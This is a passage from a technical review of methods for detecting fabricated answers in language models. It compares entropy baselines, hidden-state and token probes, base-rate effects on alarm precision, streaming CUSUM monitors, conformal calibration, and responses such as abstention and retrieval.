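| Token entropy, averaged over the answer | after the answer | 0.674 | 0.566 | 0.587 |
| Linear probe, plain average of states | before | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Attention probe, greedy label | before | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.622 |
| Attention probe, soft target | before | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| Attention probe, soft target | after the answer | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.715 |

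The weighted average contributed more than the soft target. On SQuAD, it added 0.12 to the linear probe's AUROC, and the soft target added another 0.03. The linear probe did worse than entropy on two of the three collections, so access to hidden states alone is not enough to beat entropy.

The comparison also puts entropy at a disadvantage. The baseline averages entropy over the whole answer, and the study did not test the entropy of the first answer token. The questions all come with passages, a setting in which Hajji and colleagues also found entropy weak (section 4). The closest test on questions answered from memory is Snyder and colleagues' experiment (section 4), in which classifiers that used internal activations reached higher AUROCs than those that used next-token probabilities.

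Waiting until the model had answered improved the soft-target probe's average AUROC by 0.04 on SQuAD, by almost nothing on Natural Questions, and by 0.07 on HotpotQA. The largest gain on HotpotQA was 0.14, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Miftakhova and Zaytsev explain that on multi-step questions, more of the uncertainty arises during generation. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a model has to identify the director and then find the birthplace. The prompt's hidden states may reflect that both facts are in the passages without indicating whether the model will combine them correctly.

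This explanation is plausible but untested, and one model does not fit it. For Qwen3.5, the largest and strongest of the five, the probe's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.75 both before and after the answer. Some of the HotpotQA results also look doubtful. In five of ten cases, the greedy-label and soft-target probes have the same AUROC to four digits, which is very unlikely for classifiers trained on different labels.

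Prompt-time probes did much worse on long answers. On RAGTruth's document-based answers, an attention probe trained on ordinary labels had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.65 for three models. Entropy over the finished answers scored 0.63, 0.52 and 0.67. TPA, which also needs the finished answer, did much better on the same three models (section 4).

### Models that take images

Prompt-time probes have scored highest on questions about pictures. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, G and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters 10,000 image questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labeled the answers, and its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

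They then trained small neural networks on three kinds of state: the output of the image encoder, the hidden state of the last image token, and the hidden state of the last question token. The question token's state, which can combine the picture with the question, worked best in seven of the eight models, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 at the final layer. In the eighth, FastVLM, that AUROC was only 0.61. The signal builds up through the layers. In Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.72 at the first layer tested, 0.92 halfway through, and 0.93 at the end.

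Averaged over the models, the AUROC in each of the eight subject areas was below the overall average of 0.87. It was 0.86 for recognizing attributes such as color, 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, and 0.46 for video and the order of events.

Differences in difficulty between areas can produce this pattern. The models fabricated 47% of their answers about video and the order of events, but only 7% of those about attributes. A probe that only recognized the area would rank most video questions above most attribute questions, which would raise the overall AUROC but not the AUROC within an area. The 0.93 therefore partly measures how well the probe recognizes difficult kinds of question. This could help to route such questions to a stronger model, but not to decide which of two similar questions is riskier.

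The figures for each area are uncertain. Only 170 of the questions concerned video or the order of events, and the researchers held out a fifth of the data, which leaves about 34 of these questions for evaluation. Knowledge and identity, with 646 questions, is the area closest to the invented facts discussed in earlier sections. Two-thirds of all the questions needed only a yes or no answer. Kogilathota and colleagues did not compare their probes with entropy.

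### What is still open when the prompt ends

A prompt-time score is the same whatever the model goes on to write. If the model samples tokens with some randomness, one prompt can lead to a sound answer the first time and a fabrication the second, as in Akarlar's repeated sampling (section 7), and the score cannot separate the two. Suppose half of all prompts carry a fabrication risk of 0.2 and the other half a risk of 0.8. A probe that estimated every risk perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.80, and more training data could not improve it.

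Greedy decoding removes this limit, but others remain. A biography may contain thirty claims, and one score for the whole answer does not show which ones are false. A model that reasons or searches the web first may find the missing fact, or introduce an error, long after prefill. A system could run the probe again just before the final answer, but that would lose most of the lead time.

### Scoring each token of a long answer

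Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored every token as the model wrote it. Their targets were fabricated entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text. They produced the training labels as follows:

1. They asked five open models for detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and research literature.
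2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer and marked each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two counted as fabricated.
3. Each token in an entity received that entity's label, and all other tokens received the label 0.

The probe is the logistic classifier from the start of this section, applied to each token's hidden state near the top of the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

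Ordinary training would not suit this rule. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but every token carries the label "fabricated", so the probe would have to learn to sound an alarm at "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-max loss, which looks only at the highest score in each entity:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

BCE is the cross-entropy defined above. The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities, with the maximum taken within each entity. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens in entities and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the token-by-token term dominates at first and the span-max term later.

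If a fabricated entity's three tokens score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token-by-token losses before weighting are 2.30, 2.30 and 0.11, but the span-max loss is 0.11 because it uses only the highest score. For a supported entity, the span-max loss is low only if every token scores low.

A second version of the probe adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, which change the hidden states so that fabrications become easier to detect. For Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the results below give the AUROC, with the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 10% in parentheses:

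| Signal | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) |

Unlike most of the studies in section 3, this comparison sets fabricated names and dates against supported ones instead of against all other tokens. Entropy gives some information about which are fabricated, but at the same false-alarm rate the linear probe finds more than twice as many fabrications in long answers. The probe with adapters still misses more than a quarter of them. The medical questions were absent from the training data, so the probes worked on at least one new subject, but section 8 describes new datasets on which probes fail.

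Entropy did better on trivia in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe and 0.965 for the probe with adapters. Keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five made the test easier, but entropy and the probes were tested on the same questions. In the larger model, entropy's AUROC was lower, at 0.842, and the linear probe's was higher, at 0.948. This agrees with the evidence in section 2 that token probabilities become less informative as models grow, although it involves only two models.

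A more complex probe may not add much. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a multi-layer network on the same kind of data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the hit rate on long answers rose from 69% to 70%. They report a larger gain in AUROC, from 0.90 to 0.95, but they list identical values for AUROC and accuracy, so one is probably wrong.

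These token probes do not warn early. The model computes a token's hidden state only after the software has picked that token, whereas the entropy at that position is available just before the pick. The probe's score may also peak several tokens into the entity, and half of the entities in one test set were at least five tokens long. Training discourages earlier alarms, because the tokens just before a fabricated name are usually labeled 0. Obeso and colleagues do not report lead times. A system could compensate by holding back the last few tokens until the probe has scored them.

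### How far to trust the labels

All these results depend on labels that Claude produced with the help of web searches. Obeso and colleagues audited these labels in two ways. First, a person checked 50 random entities without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true rate of agreement could be from about 72% to 92%.

Second, the researchers took passages from Wikipedia, had a model reword them, and planted 904 errors. The labeling process caught 729 (80.6%). It never marked a planted error as supported, so it missed the other 175 by failing to pick them out for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

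If false flags occurred at that rate and one entity in five were really fabricated, about 39% of the "fabricated" labels would be wrong. A score that tracked the truth perfectly, but not the labeling errors, would then have an AUROC of only about 0.81 against those labels. The probe with adapters reached 0.90, possibly because fabrications were more common than one in five or because Claude made fewer mistakes on real answers than on the reworded passages.

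The probe may also have partly learned Claude's labeling habits. Claude had instructions to be skeptical of very specific or obscure claims and to mark any it could not confirm as unverifiable, and these then counted as fabricated. A probe could score well on such labels by detecting obscurity. Using a stronger Claude model as the labeler changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but both models followed the same approach, so they may share a bias. A larger human audit of obscure but true claims would help settle the question.

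### Cost, access and training data

| | First-token entropy | Semantic entropy | Prompt-time probe | Token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest warning | just before the first answer token | after several sampled answers | end of prefill | just after each token |
| Access needed | token probabilities | text | hidden states | hidden states |
| Extra work per answer | almost none | about ten more answers | milliseconds | milliseconds |
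| Labeled training answers | none | none | thousands | thousands, checked entity by entity |

Entropy still needs some labeled answers to set a sensible threshold, but far fewer than a probe needs for training.

Once a probe exists, running it takes very little time. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), several probe designs took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds, while Llama 2 took about 4.3 seconds to generate an answer. Kogilathota and colleagues' networks took 10 to 15 milliseconds.

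Most of the work is in preparing the training data. The soft targets for SQuAD required ten answers to each of 8,456 training prompts, or about 85,000 answers for every model. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 labeled answers. The type of answer also matters. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and training on more trivia answers did not close the gap.

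Another drawback of adapters is that, unlike linear probes, they change the model itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without a constraint reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised accuracy to 71.2%, and the AUROC on long answers fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

For most users, the biggest obstacle to using probes is that they cannot read a hosted model's hidden states (section 1). They could instead pass the finished text through an open model and probe that model. Obeso and colleagues tested this among their five open models, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model's probe scored its own text. But probes on larger models worked better, and text from larger models was harder to check, possibly because it contained true facts that the smaller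 model had not learned. Both problems apply when a small open model checks a frontier model's answers. This method also needs the finished text, so it cannot give the warning at the end of prefill that makes probes attractive.

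## How many false alarms would a warning system raise?

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.82, the average Gabriel and Wang measured for first-token entropy, and 5% of answers are fabricated. If the threshold is set so that the detector flags 10% of the answers that are not fabricated, about four in five alarms would be false. With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss most of the fabrications.

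### From hit rate to precision

Suppose a system gives N answers and a share π of them are fabrications. A detector with hit rate h flags hπN fabrications. If its false-alarm rate is f, it also flags f(1 − π)N sound answers. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision:

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

The formula needs h and f at a particular threshold, and AUROC does not supply them. A common simplification is to assume that the scores of sound answers follow a normal distribution, and that the scores of fabrications follow another with the same spread but a higher mean. The AUROC then determines the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, and this distance determines the hit rate at any false-alarm rate:

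d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

h = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.82 gives d ≈ 1.29. For 1,000 answers, of which 50 are fabrications and 950 are sound, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 of 50 | 95 | 21% |
| 1% | 8 of 50 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.57% | 5 of 50 | 5 | 50% |

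A precision of 50% requires as many hits as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate f must equal hπ/(1 − π). At a base rate of 5%, that is one-nineteenth of the hit rate h. If the system still caught half of the fabrications, an f of 2.6% would be enough. But raising the threshold to reduce f also lowers the hit rate, so f has to fall to 0.57%, at which point the system misses 45 of the 50 fabrications.

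The strongest probe in Obeso and colleagues' tests caught 72% of fabricated names and dates in long answers at a 10% false-alarm rate. At those rates, the detector in this example would produce 36 hits and 95 false alarms, a precision of 27%. Even if it caught all 50 fabrications, its precision would reach only 34% at the same false-alarm rate.

### Equal AUROCs, unequal alarms

The normal curves are an assumption, and detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at a strict threshold. For example, a detector could score 64% of fabrications higher than any sound answer but be unable to tell the other 36% from sound answers. Its AUROC would be 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. Entropy would behave somewhat like this if it detected every guess but missed every confident error.

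Another detector might only recognize difficult questions. Suppose that it scores every fabrication like a sound answer to a question from the hardest 36%. It ranks fabrications above the remaining 64% of sound answers and does no better than chance against the hardest ones, so its AUROC is also 0.82. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the three detectors compare as follows:

| Detector with AUROC 0.82 | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Precision |
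|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes 64% of fabrications, misses the rest | 32 of 50 | 10 | 77% |
| Normal distributions | 8 of 50 | 10 | 44% |
| Recognizes only difficult questions | 1 of 50 | 10 | 13% |

AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm sounds. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. These loops are not fabrications, but an alarm for them should also sound before they start. In one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged a seven times larger share of the last 256 tokens before the loop than the probe at the worst layer. A rule that only checked whether the response had reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could not raise an alarm until the loop had ended.

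### Twenty errors in 1,161 reviews

A test on scientific peer reviews shows the effect of a low base rate in practice. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect false claims about a paper in expert reviews of it. Two annotators compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the papers and found such errors in 20 reviews, a base rate of 1.7% per review. The test provides no evidence about early warning, because human reviewers made the errors and the detectors read the finished text.

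| Detector | Errors caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 20 of 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 of 20 | 337 | 29.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 of 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |

The trained Qwen model found every error but raised almost 13 false alarms for each one, a precision of 7%. On artificial data, where half of the reviews contained a planted error, its precision was 87%. It caught 85% of the planted errors, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the error-free reviews. At a base rate of 1.7%, those same rates would give a precision of about 10%. Most of the fall from 87% to 7% therefore comes from the rarity of real errors, and only a little from worse detection.

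Whether 252 false alarms are too many depends on who receives them. An editor checking for errors can read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. But if a conference sent every flagged review back to its author, it would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Claude's result shows that a strong model can achieve a low false-alarm rate when it can compare the finished text with its source. Claude missed three of the 20 errors and the trained model caught all of them, but with so few errors the true hit rates are uncertain (section 8).

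Lin and colleagues also inspected 200 consecutive flags that a trained detector had raised in a larger set of reviews, and confirmed 11. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who had accurately quoted an exaggerated claim in the paper under review. A detector that compares statements with facts can easily attribute the paper's exaggeration to the reviewer.

### What base rate to expect

A model's base rate depends heavily on the questions it is asked. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, put eight sets of questions to ten models and had another language model mark the answers. The share of wrong answers ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%. It averaged 35% for the open models and 21% for four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini and three versions of GPT-4.1). Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection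 of Hallucination Onset*, reports that 943 of the 2,700 answers (35%) in the test part of RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers from section 3, contain at least one unsupported span.

With the hit rates from the running example, these base rates give:

| Base rate | Where it occurred | Precision at f = 10% | Precision at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Peer reviews with an error | 8% | 21% |
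| 4% | Lowest rate in Villani and colleagues | 17% | 39% |
| 21% | OpenAI models, average | 57% | 80% |
| 27% | All ten models, median | 65% | 85% |
| 35% | RAGTruth answers | 73% | 89% |

These figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026, which probably answer more of the same questions correctly. Warnings would then be less precise. If a new model reduced the base rate from 27% to 4% and the detector's rates stayed the same, precision at f = 10% would fall from 65% to 17%, although users would see far fewer fabrications. But the detector's rates would change too, since the remaining errors may be the ones the model makes most confidently.

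For the same reason, every published precision figure, including the 71.8% that Badu reports for tokens (section 3), depends on the detector's test data. Precision also depends on whether an alarm covers a whole answer or a single claim. If 2% of claims are fabrications and each answer contains 30 independent claims, about 45% of answers contain at least one fabrication. An alarm about a whole answer will then often be right, but the base rate for a single claim is still 2%.

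Low base rates are also hard to measure, because labeling errors can outnumber the actual fabrications. The labeling process in Obeso and colleagues' study (section 5) would give a base rate of about 16% even for text with no fabrications.

### A check at every token

The examples so far assume one check per answer. A monitor that checks every token has many chances to misfire. If each check on a sound answer has a probability a of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the share of sound answers with at least one alarm after n tokens is

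f = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the monitor misfires on 1% of tokens (a = 1%) and each answer has 300 tokens (n = 300), it raises a false alarm on 95% of sound answers (f = 95%), or 903 of the 950 in the running example. To keep f at 10%, the monitor could misfire only about once in 2,800 tokens. Itkin calculates that, for answers of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

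Existing detectors are far from this. Itkin tested several that check each token's measurements as the text appears, and set their thresholds to allow one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens on average, or roughly one per answer. Even with this many false alarms, the detectors caught only 24% to 40% of the points where hallucinations began.

The fastest of them was a CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector, a method that factories have long used to notice when a process goes wrong. It keeps a running total of the evidence:

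Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

The fraction compares how likely the measurements xₜ are in fabricated text with how likely they are in sound text. Evidence of fabrication raises the total, and evidence of sound text lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set limit. Itkin's version uses a neural network to estimate the evidence. When it caught the start of a fabrication, the alarm came 11.5 tokens later on average.

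A classical result gives an approximate lower limit for this delay:

delay ≥ ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of sound tokens between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each fabricated token provides. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, so for γ = 100 the minimum is about 1.3 tokens. For γ = 12,000, which corresponds to 1% of 120-token answers, it is still only 2.7. In principle, then, a monitor could be far stricter at little cost in speed. In practice, Itkin's detector extracts less than a quarter of the available evidence from each token.

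Loosening the threshold lowered the monitor's hit rate, from 32% at one false alarm per 200 tokens to 24% at one per 100 and 19% at one per 50. This is probably because the monitor stops at its first alarm, and a loose threshold often makes it stop before the fabrication has begun, which counts as a false alarm instead of a hit.

#### When false alarms cluster

The calculation above assumes that checks on neighboring tokens are independent. If false alarms cluster, the same number of flagged tokens affects fewer answers. Suppose that a monitor flags 1% of sound tokens, always in runs of ten. A 300-token answer then contains 0.3 runs on average. If the runs fall at random, about 26% of sound answers trigger an alarm, compared with 95% when checks are independent. With runs of 30 tokens, the figure is about 10%. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes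 measuring this clustering directly, as the average length of a run of false alarms.

How much false alarms cluster depends on the signal. The score from Itkin's network changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.94 between one token and the next, so its false alarms should come in runs. For raw entropy, Villani and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.06 between neighboring tokens, so a monitor of raw entropy would raise false alarms nearly as often as the independent case predicts. However, the typical answer in their question sets had only 4 to 15 tokens. With ten tokens, their test for independence would miss even a correlation of 0.6, so the result is weak evidence about long answers.

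A developer can avoid modeling the dependence by counting how many whole responses trigger an alarm. De Negri and colleagues run the monitor over held-out healthy responses and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of them do. This count includes the effect of any clustering, but the false alarm rate holds only for responses of similar length. If a threshold raises alarms in 5% of 100-token responses, and successive 100-token stretches are independent, it raises them in about 14% of 300-token responses.

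*The Detectability Gap* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Its detector checks each answer at up to 31 points while the model fills in the text, with a threshold that keeps the total false-alarm rate across those checks at or below 30%. The detector caught 66% of fabrications on TriviaQA, 69% on HotpotQA and 88% on PopQA. At a 30% false-alarm rate, it would catch 33 to 44 of the 50 fabrications in the running example and raise 285 false alarms, a precision of 10% to 13%.

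### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A precision of 10% may be perfectly acceptable if the system responds to an alarm by running a quick search. Let p be the probability that a particular answer is a fabrication, B the net benefit of responding when it is, and C the net cost of responding when it is sound. Responding is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

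Suppose a fabrication does 100 units of harm if it reaches the user. A search counts as 1 unit of harm and lets the system correct 60% of fabrications, so B is 59 and C is 1. The system should search whenever the risk is above 1.7%. Refusing to answer prevents all the harm from a fabrication, but it can deprive the user of a sound answer worth, say, 50 units. B is then 100 and C is 50, so the system should refuse only when the risk is above 33%.

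In the running example, these limits correspond to false-alarm rates of 59% for the search and 0.85% for the refusal. The net gain per 1,000 answers, compared with never responding, is:

| False-alarm rate | Search | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (respond to every answer) | 2,000 | −42,500 |
| 59% | **2,200** | −23,400 |
| 10% | 1,400 | −2,200 |
| 0.85% | 400 | **280** |

At f = 10%, the warnings are useful if they trigger a search, but they do more harm than good if they trigger a refusal. The table also shows that the detector adds little with either response, even at the best threshold. Searching only when warned gains just 10% more than searching every time, and refusing when warned prevents so few fabrications that it removes only about 6% of the 5,000 units of harm. Weighting the harms differently would change these figures. Section 7 covers how well the responses work.

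This rule requires a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, the method with the second-highest AUROC had actual fabrication rates of 39% to 69% where its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20. A system that applied the 33% limit to the raw scores would let these answers through, even though refusal was the better choice throughout those score ranges. Good calibration isn't enough either. The best-calibrated method had an AUROC of 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A detector can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the base rate as its score, but those scores can't distinguish fabricated answers from correct ones.

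Even a well-calibrated score needs correcting when the base rate changes. If a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of sound and fabricated answers and uses it where 5% of answers are fabricated, they have to divide the odds p/(1 − p) for each score p by 19. A score of 0.5 then means a 5% risk of fabrication, and a score of 0.9 means 32%, which is just below the limit for refusing.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

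When the costs are unclear, a developer can decide how many false alarms are tolerable and set the threshold accordingly. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. The developer collects n sound answers and records their scores s₁ to sₙ. A new answer with score s gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and the system sounds an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 99 sound answers and α = 5%, it sounds when no more than four of them score at least as high as the new one.

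If the new answer is sound and comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Its chance of ranking in the top five is therefore 5% if there are no ties, and ties can only lower that chance. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order in which the answers were collected does not affect their joint distribution.

*GridAnchor* (2026) uses this method to check claims by AI agents that manage an energy system. It calibrates six kinds of claim separately because their scores have different distributions. Separate calibration addresses a gap in the basic guarantee, which covers only the average false-alarm rate. An overall rate of 5% could consist of 1% on five-sixths of the questions and 25% on the rest, perhaps those about obscure subjects.

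GridAnchor also has to test several claims at once. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most q·i/m, and flags the claims with the i smallest p-values. With q = 10% and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.04, 0.3 and 0.7, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so it flags the first three claims.

For independent claims, this standard procedure keeps the expected share of false flags in each batch at or below q. Across many batches, the overall share can be higher, because a batch without flags counts as having no false ones. With q set at 10%, if 950 of 1,000 batches are entirely sound, up to 95 of them can raise a flag. If all 95 do, and the system also flags all 50 batches that contain a fabrication, only about a third of the flagged batches will contain one.

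#### Guaranteeing hits instead

Developers can also calibrate on fabrications and guarantee the hit rate, but then nothing limits the false alarms. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, did this for a detector that measures how closely an answer resembles the retrieved documents. The target was to flag 95% of fabrications, and the detector came within two percentage points of it on all four datasets. The false-alarm rates were:

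| Dataset | Source of the fabrications | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | several models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

On HaluEval, the detector flagged every correct answer and still missed 5.5% of the fabrications. The method had no useful signal to calibrate. GPT-4o mini judged the same answers without any guarantee and caught 67% of the fabrications, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. The perfect result on swapped answers also shows the risk of calibrating on artificial errors, which can be much easier to detect than real ones.

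Exchangeability fails whenever the new answers differ systematically from the calibration set. A new version of the model, longer answers or a different mix of topics can all raise the false-alarm rate unnoticed. The developer also has to know which calibration answers are sound. Fabrications included by mistake tend to have high scores and raise the threshold, which reduces both false alarms and hits. If labels are unavailable and fabrications are rare, the developer can keep the false-alarm rate low by limiting the share of all answers that trigger an alarm. If that share is 10% and 5% of answers are fabrications, the false-alarm rate is at most 10.5%.

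### Testing the distribution of entropy

Villani and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, offer a guarantee specific to entropy. They treat detection as a statistical test of whether an answer's token entropies could have come from the distribution typical of sound answers. The reference curve F(z) is the share of tokens in sound calibration answers with an entropy of at most z. A new answer's score combines its mean and its highest token entropy:

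score = √(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy))

If the mean is higher than 80% of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.87. The score includes the maximum to catch a single uncertain token that the mean would dilute.

For a suitable threshold, they prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²)

Here m is the number of tokens, μ₀ is the mean entropy of sound text, μ is the higher mean that corresponds to the threshold, and d is the size of the vocabulary. The limit shrinks rapidly as answers get longer, but it is very weak for short ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5 between μ and μ₀, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below 70% for a 100-token answer. An answer would need nearly 1,300 tokens for the limit to fall below 1%.

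The proof also assumes that the entropies in a sound answer are independent draws from one common distribution. The low correlation between neighboring tokens only partly supports this. Some sound answers may have higher entropy throughout, for instance because the subject allows many wordings, and a correlation measured within each answer cannot detect that. Such an answer would look more suspicious as it grew longer, whereas the formula predicts that errors decline with length. Villani and colleagues confirmed this decline only on artificial sequences, made by drawing token entropies independently from a pool, so the assumption was true by construction.

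They also report that the AUROC hardly changed when half of the reference tokens came from fabricated answers. But AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A contaminated reference curve could shift every score without changing the ranking, which would change the number of false alarms at a fixed threshold.

As a detector, the test performs little better than simpler measures. Its median AUROC over 80 pairings of model and question set was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the average entropy of the answer. Villani and colleagues computed the test's AUROC on the same answers they had used to build the reference curve. If scores are normally distributed and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.653 would catch 12 of the 50 fabrications in the running example and raise 95 false alarms, a precision of 11%.

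## Can anything useful be done once the warning sounds?

A warning is useful only if the response to it removes more errors than it creates. In experiments, passing doubtful questions to a stronger model and giving it more text to read has improved accuracy. Editing the original model's internal activations has sometimes worked when the right answer was already in the prompt. Asking the original model to revise its reasoning has not helped.

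### Five responses and what they cost

| Response | When the warning must come | Cost | Effect on a sound answer flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | before the user sees the claim | none beyond the lost answer | loses it |
| Retrieve documents | ideally at the end of prefill, before there is a draft to discard | a search and a longer prompt | usually keeps it, but a misleading passage can overturn it |
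| Pass the question to a stronger model or a person | before the user sees the claim | a second answer, or someone's time | usually keeps it, after a delay |
| Generate again | at the first answer token or later, but before the user sees it | the discarded tokens and the new ones | can replace it with an error |
| Edit activations | before the onset | little computation, but access to the model and labeled examples | can turn it into an error |

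For a base rate π, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, the average net benefit per answer is

πh·r·L − (1 − π)f·b·V − [πh + (1 − π)f]·c

The three terms are the errors removed, the sound answers lost and the running cost. Here r is the share of flagged fabrications the response removes, and b is the share of flagged sound answers it spoils. L is the harm from a fabrication, V is the value of a sound answer, and c is the cost of one response.

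In section 6's cost example, the search had r = 60% and b = 0, and searching every time gained 2,000 units per 1,000 answers. If the search also spoils 5% of the sound answers it is applied to, at a loss of 50 units each, searching every time loses about 400 units. Searching only after a warning, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, still gains about 1,200. A detector is therefore most useful when the response to a warning can do damage.

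### Declining to answer

Declining to answer removes every flagged fabrication (r = 100%) but also loses every flagged sound answer (b = 100%). It works at any point before the user sees the claim, and if the warning comes at the end of prefill, declining also saves the compute needed to generate the answer.

The benefit of withholding answers is easy to overstate. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, distinguishes the share of all questions that receive a false answer from the share of given answers that are false. If 5% of a system's 1,000 answers are fabrications and it withholds 120 answers at random, the first share falls from 5% to 4.4%, but the second stays at 5%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that random withholding lowers the hallucination rate "without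 improving a single decision".

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, Section 6's detector would also withhold 120 answers, but 25 of them would be fabrications. The other 95 would be correct answers, which *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls "lost value". The share of false answers among those given would fall to 2.8%.

A system can reduce this loss by withholding only part of an answer. In Huang's example, a document gives the location of an event but not its date, so the system should state the location and leave out the date. A token probe like those in section 5 could trigger this partway through an answer.

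### Retrieving documents

A search can supply a missing fact, which the model's internal signals cannot. Huang reports that search results raised GPT-4's strict accuracy by 47 percentage points on FreshQA, a test that includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models also lack information about events after their training unless they look it up.

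Retrieval can also make a model's answers less accurate. *URAG* (2026) compares several retrieval methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On general questions, the model's accuracy was 55% without retrieval, 66% with a method called Fusion and 31% with one called FiD. On coding questions, FiD reduced accuracy from 88% to 28%, so the model must have answered wrongly at least two-thirds of the questions it got right without retrieval.

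A good trigger can avoid some of this damage. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence, and let it search and answer again when its confidence was low. On 2,500 questions from five collections, the system searched for 48% and got 41.6% exactly right, which was better than searching every time. The warning came after the model had drafted an answer, so every search meant discarding a draft.

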